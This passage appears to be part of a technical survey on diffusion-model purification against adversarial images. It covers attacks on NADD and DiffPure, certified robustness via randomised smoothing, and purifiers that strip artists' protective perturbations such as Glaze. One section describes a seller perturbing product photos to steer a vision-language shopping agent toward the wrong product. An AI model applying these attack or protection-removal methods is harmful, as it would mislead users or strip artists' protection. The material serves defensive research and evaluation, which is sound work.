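The published settings make $w_i$ about 0.9 at every corrected step, so each such step replaces most of the image with the target. After a few of these steps, hardly any of the initial noise is left. The target retains the perturbation because $u$ is shorter than a full 8/255 perturbation and points in a random direction. The purification must therefore happen almost entirely in the last, uncorrected steps. An experiment in *NADD* supports this, since robust accuracy was close to zero when the correction never stopped.

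On this reading, "amplified noise" is misleading, because NADD's last steps run a denoiser set for a noise level of 0.585, roughly that of 167 DiffPure steps, on an image that contains much less noise. This resembles Liu and Wei's "reverse only" purifier, which was more robust than the full process.

The paper's theorem is not evidence against this, because it bounds the distance between the corrected image and the image the purifier received, which under attack is the adversarial one.

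NADD's CIFAR-10 evaluation meets the standard of the tests that lowered DiffPure's figures. It used PGD with 200 steps, exact gradients and 20 purifications per gradient, on 512 images. At 8/255, NADD's robust accuracy was 59.52% with WideResNet-28-10 and 60.01% with WideResNet-70-16, with clean accuracy of about 90.5%. Under an l2 budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy was about 85%. These are the best results among the purifiers described here that were tested with a sound gradient attack. Part of the improvement may come from NADD's diffusion model, EDM, which also made a better purifier than DiffPure's model in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

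Nobody has yet reported an attack designed for NADD, and *NADD* leaves that to future work. An obvious attack would use a surrogate that skips the noising and correction, add a random $u$ to the input and differentiate through only the last denoising steps. The surrogate would be shorter and less random than the real purifier. Kassis and colleagues also recommend at least 64 purifications per gradient, three times as many as this test used.

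NADD's ImageNet result, 44.23% robust accuracy at 4/255, is less reliable because it was measured with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD's robust accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD, and a similar difference on ImageNet would leave it in the low thirties. The paper calls the ImageNet result a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarially trained networks in its comparison date from 2021 or earlier.

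### Running costs and the comparison with adversarial training

Li and colleagues found that DiffPure does not need a long reverse process when it uses deterministic DDIM sampling. With 100 denoising steps, its accuracy was 93.50% on clean images and 41.21% under attack. With one step, it was 91.80% and 41.41%. When they cut ADBM's steps from five to one, its accuracy fell by only two points at 8/255. Using few steps does not work with DDPM's random sampling, where five steps lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy to 68.75%.

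Labelling a CIFAR-10 image on one GPU took 4.42 seconds with 100 denoising steps, 0.25 seconds with five and 0.06 seconds with one. Purifiers with fewer steps are also easier to test properly, because a full attack on a five-step purifier takes about as much computation as running AutoAttack on an ordinary benchmark.

For ImageNet, *NADD* reports 1.08 seconds per image on a faster processor, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure. Its advertised 47-fold speed-up is relative to a purifier by Lee and Kim that processes each image eight times and takes 46.98 seconds.

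The table collects the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with the attack behind each one. All rows use WideResNet-70-16 except DiffAP's, which uses WideResNet-28-10.

| Purifier | Gradients | Clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt, developers' test | One-step approximation | 95.18% | 71.48% |
| ScoreOpt, re-test | Exact, 20 purifications | 91.41% | 13.28% |
| DiffAP | Five-step surrogate, 5 purifications | 95.90% | 82–84% |
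| ADBM | Exact, 20 purifications | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| NADD | Exact, 20 purifications | 90.68% | 60.01% |

Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network outperforms both soundly tested purifiers, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, and it labels an image in one pass. Its drawback is the computation needed to train it. ADBM, by contrast, needs 30,000 fine-tuning steps, about a tenth of the diffusion model's original training, and Li and colleagues ran their experiments on four consumer graphics cards. A developer without the computing power to retrain a large classifier might accept a purifier's lower accuracy, but would then have to run a diffusion network on every input.

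Li and colleagues argue that purifiers do better in practice, where attackers rarely know the parameters. Under three attacks that only query the system, ADBM kept about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76% to 82% for the best adversarially trained network. Under an attack transferred from an undefended classifier, both scored about 90%. The query attacks compare the system's outputs for slightly different images, and a purifier's randomness makes those comparisons less reliable. The transfer attack did not account for the purifier. An attacker who suspected a diffusion purifier could download a public diffusion model and compute perturbations through it, as Carlini and Wagner did with their own copies of MagNet.

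## Certified robustness from a diffusion denoiser

Testing a defence with an attack gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, which a later attack may lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound by proving, with a stated confidence, that no perturbation shorter than a certain l2 length can change the system's answer. Diffusion models work well as denoisers for this method, and in 2022 one such system certified 71% of its ImageNet test images for perturbations up to length 0.5. The guarantee holds even against adaptive attacks, but it covers only small perturbations.

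### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In practice the system adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let $p$ be the probability of that label on a single noisy copy. If $p$ exceeds one half, $g$ gives the same label to every image within the certified radius

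$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(a)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

To see where the radius comes from, suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. The whole cloud of noisy copies then moves by $\delta$. Many different classifiers label a share $p$ of the original cloud correctly, and Cohen and colleagues looked for the one that does worst on the shifted cloud. It has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the boundary lies at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the shift, the correct share is

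$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $R$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the correct share to 91% at worst, and one of length 1.16 could lower it to 50%. The bound is tight because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same $p$ fails. A particular network may be more robust than its certificate guarantees, but proving that requires more information than $p$.

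Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. The certification procedure therefore classifies $n$ noisy copies and calculates a lower confidence bound for $p$ from the count. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of error. For 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence,

$$0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.8\,\sigma.$$

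Ten times as many copies would raise this cap only to about $4.35\,\sigma$. A large radius therefore needs strong noise, which makes the image harder to recognise and lowers $p$.

DiffPure with a majority vote is a smoothed classifier, since it adds Gaussian noise to the input and uses only the noisy copy afterwards. At its usual CIFAR-10 setting, $\sigma$ is about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. If all 100,000 runs agreed, they would certify a radius of 0.65. A perturbation of 8/255 can have a length of 1.74, or ten times $\sigma$, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness to perturbations of that size, and only attacks can test the system against them.

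### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so smoothing such a classifier directly certifies almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, a standard ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% without the denoiser and 33% with it. Cohen and colleagues' network reached 49%.

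Training the denoiser on squared pixel error worked less well than training it to make the classifier's prediction for the denoised image match its label for the clean one. The second method left strange artefacts in the images, as did the guided denoiser of 2017, which used a similar loss. When Salman and colleagues treated the ResNet-50 as a black box and trained the denoiser against substitute classifiers, it still certified 31%. They also put such denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services and certified some of the services' predictions without knowing anything about the underlying models.

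Attackers broke the guided denoiser because it had to remove perturbations that they could choose after it was trained. A denoiser used for smoothing only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender adds, which Salman and colleagues describe as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian denoising.

### Why the guarantee survives adaptive attacks

The theorem holds for any deterministic or random function $f$, so $f can be the denoiser and classifier together. If the denoiser is poor, the classifier mislabels more noisy copies, $p$ falls, and the radius shrinks or the system certifies nothing. Any certificate it does produce is still valid, because the label counts already include the denoiser's mistakes. The calculation uses no gradients, so obfuscated gradients can't inflate the radius.

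The guarantee holds only if the denoiser sees just the noisy copy of the input. GDMP uses the input again for guidance at every step, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends certification to guided denoising with methods from differential privacy, which track how much information each noisy use of the input reveals.

The defender must also draw the noise after the attacker has settled on an image. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could search for an image for which the vote over those noisy copies is wrong. A programming error can also produce a false certificate, just as it can produce a false measurement of robust accuracy.

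### One denoising step from a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Smoothing adds noise to the image without shrinking it, whereas the model expects $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$. Multiplying the smoothed image $x + \sigma\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ makes the two match if

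$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

For each noisy copy, the system finds the time step $t$ that satisfies this equation, rescales the copy, runs the diffusion network once to estimate the clean image, and classifies the estimate. The network takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so $\sigma = 0.5$ on the usual scale becomes 1 and $\alpha_t$ is one half. With DiffPure's noise schedule, this noise level would correspond to $t^* \approx 0.26$ instead of 0.1.

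The tables give certified accuracy by l2 radius. "Best trained for smoothing" is the highest figure among earlier methods that train the classifier itself to handle noise.

| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Best trained for smoothing | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – | – |
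| Diffusion model, one step | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Best trained for smoothing | 74.9% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion model, one step | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

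The diffusion model helps most at small radii. Carlini and colleagues claim the best ImageNet results up to a radius of 2, although their table lists a slightly better result from another method at 1.5 and at 2.0. They also used classifiers trained on larger datasets than most competing methods used. On CIFAR-10, the extra data mattered little after fine-tuning, since a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

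Each figure in these tables uses the best of several noise levels, so no single system achieves a whole row. On ImageNet, the version with $\sigma = 0.25$ labels 82.8% of clean images correctly and certifies 71.1% at a radius of 0.5. It certifies none at 1.0, because its certified radius can't exceed 0.8 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The version with $\sigma = 1$ certifies 29.5% at a radius of 2, but it labels only 60.0% of clean images correctly.

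A diffusion model learns to denoise at many noise levels, which partly explains its advantage over custom denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model only on noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and another on the full range. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier labelled 60.1% of images correctly when the specialised model denoised them and 72.3% when the general one did.

### Why one step did better than many

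The full reverse process gives sharper images than a single denoising step, but the classifier was less accurate on them. A single step returns a blurred but faithful average of the possible clean images. In the full process, the usual random sampler adds noise after every step, which destroys some of the remaining information about the original. The model then generates detail to replace it, and with strong noise that detail may belong to another class.

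The problem seems to be the fresh noise more than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler with 18 steps and 35 calls to the network. At $\sigma = 1$, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% with one step to 53.8% for the WideResNet, and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the larger ViT. They didn't report certified radii for this sampler, and computing them would take 35 times as many network calls as with one-step denoising.

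In attacks on DiffPure-style purifiers, fresh noise in the reverse steps raised measured robustness, partly because the attacker couldn't predict it. This unpredictability doesn't improve a certificate, which depends only on how often the noisy copies receive the right label. Extra randomness that makes the labels vary therefore reduces the certified radius.

### DensePure: a vote on every noisy copy

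*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random reverse process. To average out the randomness, it runs a ten-step reverse process 40 times for each noisy copy and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. The winning label counts as one output of $f$ in the smoothing calculation.

Suppose there are two classes and, for every noisy copy, 70% of the reverse runs lead to the right one. With one run per copy, $p$ is 0.70 and the radius is about $0.5\,\sigma$. A majority vote over 40 runs is right more than 99% of the time, which raises the radius to about $2.5\,\sigma$. On copies where most runs go wrong, the vote makes the right answer less likely. In the ImageNet experiments, adding steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote and raised it with the vote, which agrees with Carlini and colleagues' finding about random samplers.

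On ImageNet, DensePure certified 77.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 25.8% at 3.0, compared with 74.0% and 19.0% when Xiao and colleagues re-ran the one-step method. The gain on CIFAR-10 is less clear. DensePure's 64.6% at 0.5 is well above the 56.2% from the re-run, but close to the 63.0% that Carlini and colleagues had reported. DensePure also needs 400 network calls per noisy copy instead of one, so certifying an image with 10,000 copies takes four million calls.

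The paper also offers a theory of why purification works. If the reverse process starts from an adversarial image $x_a$, scaled but without added noise, the density of its output is

$$P(\hat{x}_0 = x \mid x_a) \;\propto\; p(x)\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $p(x)$ is now the density of natural images. The process therefore favours images that are both probable and close to the input. Xiao and colleagues then consider a purifier that always returns the single most probable output. Compare the true image $x_0$ with an image $x_0'$ of another class. If both are equally probable, the purifier prefers $x_0$ whenever $x_a$ is closer to it, and a higher density for $x_0$ moves the dividing line in its favour. The purifier doesn't even have to recover $x_0$, since any image with the right label will do.

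This result assumes that the score is exact. The listed conditions require only that the trained network's output changes smoothly and doesn't grow too fast, so they don't ensure accuracy. A further theorem, meant to cover real networks, equates the error in the output distribution with the network's average score error over noised natural images. That equation can't hold in general, because only its left side depends on the attacker's image. The average would have to be taken over the reverse paths that start from $x_a$, where the network may be much less accurate.

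None of this affects DensePure's certified accuracies. They come from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which needs no assumption about the score.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved the classifier and the choice of noise level. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the fact that one-step denoising returns

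$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta),$$

the clean image plus whatever the network got wrong about the noise. They search for noise $\varepsilon$ that leads to a denoised image the classifier mislabels, then train the classifier on that image. This is adversarial training against the denoiser's errors, and it leaves the denoiser unchanged. The table compares it with DensePure on ImageNet, with each paper's own run of the one-step method.

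| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as re-run for DensePure | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| One step, fine-tuned, as re-run in 2025 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| One step, trained on the denoiser's errors | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

DensePure scored higher in 2022 at three of these five radii, although Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a new record. Their method needs far less computation because it uses a smaller classifier and only one denoising step per copy. With 100 test images, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better. They certified 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. The result at 1.0 is clearly higher than the earlier ones, but the fine-tuned system from 2022 still leads at 0.25 and 0.5.

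A single noise level $\sigma$ suits either small or large radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses $\sigma$ separately for each image. An attacker might exploit this by changing the image so that the system picks a different $\sigma$. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid as long as $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed classifier therefore predicts $\sigma$ and certifies its own prediction, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 15.6% to 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. Inference takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

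*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures, with 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. It replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a valid lower bound on $p$, which a linear approximation doesn't provide unless its error is also bounded. These figures are therefore not comparable with the certificates above, which also use a different norm.

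### What the certificates cover

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness to changes up to a given l2 length, while the most common benchmarks limit the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, covering every change within 8/255 per value requires a radius of at least 1.74. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so the best system above certifies less than half of the images at that radius. On ImageNet, changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 gives an l2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the tables. The often-quoted radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of 1/255 to every value. Smoothing with other kinds of noise can certify other norms, but rotations and the low-frequency attack on DiffPure can exceed any of these limits.

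An attacker can still make the system abstain with a perturbation inside the radius. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call, and a perturbation slightly shorter than the radius can bring the vote near 50%. On unaltered ImageNet images, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

Computation is another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images per second on one GPU. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set at one noise level takes two weeks. A deployed system could use 100 copies per prediction, but it would still have to run the diffusion model and classifier on each copy.

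*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* summarises the objection that smoothing certifies only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate images. A real attacker has no reason to keep a perturbation within an l2 norm of 0.5. Certification researchers reply that untested alternatives are worse than they look, and cite the many defences that stronger attacks have broken.

DiffPure's results support this reply. Its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 0.5 fell from 78.58% to 64.06% within a year, when Kang and colleagues attacked it with better gradients. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% accuracy at that radius, using a fine-tuned classifier of the same architecture. DiffPure is about five points more accurate on clean images. However, a better attack could lower its measured robust accuracy again, but not the certified 63.8%.

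## Purifying screenshots for AI agents, and removing protective perturbations

Nearly all the tests so far used photographs about the size the diffusion model expects, and most used perturbations that people hardly notice. AI agents that read web pages face larger images and stronger perturbations. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested diffusion purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a public model that takes images and text as input.

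In the main task, the agent sees a 960-by-540-pixel web-shop page with five product photos and picks the product the user wants. A dishonest seller perturbs the photo of a different product so that the agent picks that product instead. The seller doesn't need access to the agent, because anyone can download the underlying model and compute the perturbation on it.

The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit. Such changes are visible, but two annotators still recognised the products at least as reliably as in clean photos. Websites also shrink and compress photos, which destroys many perturbations. Perturbations made without accounting for this processing fooled the agent on 41 of 60 pages before it and on two afterwards. Those optimised to survive it fooled the agent on 37 pages before and 31 afterwards.

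### Why text is hard to purify

The diffusion model works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and existing purifiers shrink their input to that size. A web-shop page has about eight times as many pixels, so small print can become illegible before purification starts. The researchers measured how much accuracy was lost on unperturbed inputs. On questions about text in photographs, a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer (DC) lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points when it shrank the image and by 4.0 points when it processed the image at full size in overlapping tiles. On web-shop pages, the losses were 16.5 and 3.0 points.

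Tiling doesn't fully solve the problem. The 4.0-point figure depends on a majority vote over 20 runs, which takes about 28 seconds per photograph at 1.41 seconds per run. Four single runs lost an average of 10.8 points. With a second agent model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking lost 58.8 points on the text questions, and tiling reduced that loss by 32.3 points, to about 26.

The agent's decision also depends on a small part of the image. Purifying only the product photos lowered clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else barely lowered it. An attack confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 25 of 50 photographs, but on only one of 21 when it changed an equal area elsewhere. A diffusion model changes the answer if it replaces a digit with another plausible one, although it can safely make the same kind of substitution in a patch of grass.

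### Noise levels, fixed and estimated

The purifiers differ mainly in how they choose the noise level. DC adds stronger noise to the region where the agent's vision network is most active and weaker noise elsewhere. SSNI estimates a level for each input, and DiffCAP uses a stopping rule based on an image network's features. The comparison also includes a single fixed level for the whole page and simple filters such as JPEG compression. The table shows the accuracy lost on 200 clean pages and the accuracy on 60 attacked pages, with noise levels given as fractions of the full noising process.

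| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% |
| DC, four denoising steps | 3.0 | 87.5% |
| Fixed level 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| Fixed level 0.175 | 2.5 | 75.0% |
| Fixed level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| Fixed level 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| Fixed level 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

The fixed noise levels show the familiar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and they account for nearly all of the robustness. Removing DC's region of stronger noise lowered accuracy by 3.3 points (95% interval from a gain of 1.7 to a loss of 9.2), and by 1.6 points on 273 new pages. SSNI's estimates made the defence worse than a fixed level that lowered clean accuracy by the same amount, which was 18.3 points more accurate under attack (interval 8.3 to 30.0). SSNI's estimator seems to treat smooth perturbations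 as ordinary picture content, because its noise level for the perturbed photo rose by only about 1%.

This result applies to strong perturbations on web-shop pages. On the text questions, SSNI scored 84.7% and DC 87.6% with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is closer to the attacks SSNI was designed for.

The paper calls these attacks grey-box, but the attacker knows only the agent's model and task, not the defence, so they are oblivious attacks in the terms used for the guided denoiser. Such an attacker can still do better by guessing the defence more accurately. On the text questions, accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 was 70.6% when the attacker had prepared only for milder compression, and 58.5% when the attacker had prepared for a wider range that included quality 20.

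### When the attacker knows the purifier

In the adaptive test, the attacker optimised each perturbation through the defence for 60 steps on the same page used for scoring. The attack used BPDA for JPEG and exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers. For randomised defences, it used EOT, averaging over two noise draws per step. Each page's score is the worst result among two new perturbations and the earlier oblivious one.

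| Defence | Pages | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 1.7–16.7% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 5.0–20.0% |
| Fixed level 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 38.3–63.3% |
| DC, four steps | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 45.0–70.0% |
| DC, stronger noise outside its region | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 70.8–90.0% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 10.0–50.0% |
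| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0.0–25.0% |

The paper emphasises that the low-compute filters lost most of their robustness, but the fixed-level purifier and standard DC lost about as many percentage points as JPEG, roughly 30 each. The purifier and DC ended up more robust than JPEG because they started higher.

The two versions of DC were less than two points apart under the oblivious attack and 23 points apart under the adaptive one. Stronger noise may matter more against an attacker who knows the purifier. But the gap may also come from noisier gradients, since the adaptive attack used only two draws per step, compared with 20 in the tests that lowered DiffPure's figures on CIFAR-10.

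The researchers also tested a longer attack on 20 pages. Accuracy with the fixed-level purifier fell from 95.0% after the first 60 steps to 80.0% with 180 steps and one restart (interval for the drop 2.5 to 30.0 points), and accuracy with DC fell from 97.5% to 95.0%. Increasing the draws from two to eight then made no difference for the fixed level and lowered accuracy with DC by another 2.5 points. But the 60-step accuracies were far above those on the full set. Either these pages were unusually easy or the check used a weaker form of the attack, so it is poor evidence that the attack on DC had converged.

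The intervals in the table reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of pages. With so few steps and draws, the diffusion purifiers' true robustness could be well below these figures.

### Perturbations that protect pictures

Artists and photographers use adversarial perturbations to protect their work, so here the attacker is the person who runs a purifier. Anyone can produce new pictures in an artist's style by training an image generator further on a few of that artist's works. Tools such as Glaze, developed at the University of Chicago, slightly alter a picture before the artist posts it, so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Glaze and a second tool, NightShade, almost nine million times. Other tools aim to spoil AI edits of photographs.

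Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. They paid online workers to compare imitations made from protected pictures with imitations made from unprotected ones, because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part. They concluded that even unskilled forgers could get around all three tools with existing software. Glaze lost much of its effect when they trained the generator with a different standard script, without trying to defeat the protection.

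In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied six methods of protection against editing to images from a benchmark of 2,100 editing tasks, then compared the edited results with edits of the unprotected originals. Such methods compute perturbations against one particular editing model, and the protection largely disappeared once a purifier based on a different kind of model had redrawn the picture. For the method that had disrupted editing most, purification reduced the FID between the two sets of edits from 78.8 to 21.1, close to the 19.3 for unprotected pictures that went through the same purifier.

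The protection lasts only until the first successful purification, because whoever has the cleaned copy can then edit it any number of times with any program. Some purification is unintentional, since ordinary editing services also redraw pictures. Zhao and colleagues advise using perturbations only as one layer of protection, together with records of a picture's origin and enforcement by platforms.

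Purification works better on some pictures than on others. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 300 artworks and counted one as protected if about half of its imitations lost the style or were too distorted to use. After strong purification, the best single method at the highest strength tested (18/255) still protected 47% to 55% of the artworks, depending on the measure. Their tool predicts, before an artwork is posted, whether no available method will protect it. By one measure of style, 33% of the artworks it warned about stayed protected, compared with 74% of the others. These scores are automated, and Hönig and colleagues consider such scores unreliable for judging style.

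### The reply from Glaze's developers

Glaze's developers call the tool "not a permanent solution" on their website and warn that a future algorithm could expose pictures that are protected now. They keep the code closed to make adaptive attacks harder.

Responding to Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's developers confirmed that the strongest of the attacks had a significant effect on Glaze's first version and some effect on the second. They objected that the attack also removes details of the style that the forger wants to copy, especially in faces and heavily textured art. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models (2025)* also describes flat, smooth artwork as easier to purify than textured work. It adds that a purifier can use a powerful image model and a lot of computation, whereas the artist can only make changes that viewers will tolerate.

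The main disagreement is about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Glaze's developers compare their tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes defeat them. They released a strengthened version, 2.1, in response to the attack, and expect artists to process their pictures again when a new version appears. Hönig and colleagues reply in effect that such tools give artists a false sense of security. Someone who trusts the protection may post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

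### Who moves second

Unlike a spam filter, which its maker can update before the next message arrives, a protective perturbation can't be updated in a copy that someone has already saved. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) made this argument about Fawkes, a tool that perturbs photographs of faces. Anyone who collects the photographs can wait for a better recognition model. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by March 2021 there was a new model that it did not fool. Newer versions of the tool don't help if the collector ignores new photographs and trains on the old ones. The same applies to an artist whose style changes slowly, although an update does protect new work in a new style.

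The advantage of moving second can be written as an inequality. Let $L(f,\delta)$ be the effect that a perturbation $\delta$ still has after a purifier $f$ has processed the image. The person choosing $\delta$ wants $L$ to be large, and the person choosing $f$ wants it to be small. Then

$$\max_\delta \min_f L(f,\delta) \;\le\; \min_f \max_\delta L(f,\delta).$$

On the left side of the inequality, the purifier is chosen in response to a fixed perturbation, as with protected artwork, while on the right the attacker responds to a fixed purifier, as with a defended classifier. The inequality holds because, for any $f'$ and $\delta'$, the minimum of $L(f,\delta')$ over $f$ is at most $L(f',\delta')$, which is at most the maximum of $L(f',\delta)$ over $\delta$.

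Whether the purifier or the perturbation is chosen first can decide the outcome entirely. Suppose there are two perturbations and two purifiers, and each purifier removes a different one of the perturbations. A defender who chooses second can always remove the perturbation, but an attacker who knows the purifier can always use the perturbation it misses. Success at cleaning pictures that are already online therefore doesn't rule out complete failure as a defence. Picking one of the two purifiers at random after the image arrives would succeed half the time, and a diffusion purifier makes a random choice of this kind when it adds fresh noise.

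The same caution applies to new protection tools. *BlurGuard (2025)* describes a protection against AI editing that remained effective against seven purification methods, all of which could defeat earlier tools. Those seven methods already existed when BlurGuard was tested, but once its protected pictures are public, anyone can develop a new method to use against them.

Acting after the attacker is also not enough when the system behind the purifier depends on very faint detail. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that recognise AI-generated images by the small errors a generative model makes when it reconstructs them. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the detectors' accuracy fell to nearly 0%, and diffusion purification gave only limited help. They attribute this to the weakness of the signal the detectors rely on. A purifier strong enough to remove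 the perturbation would probably erase that signal too.
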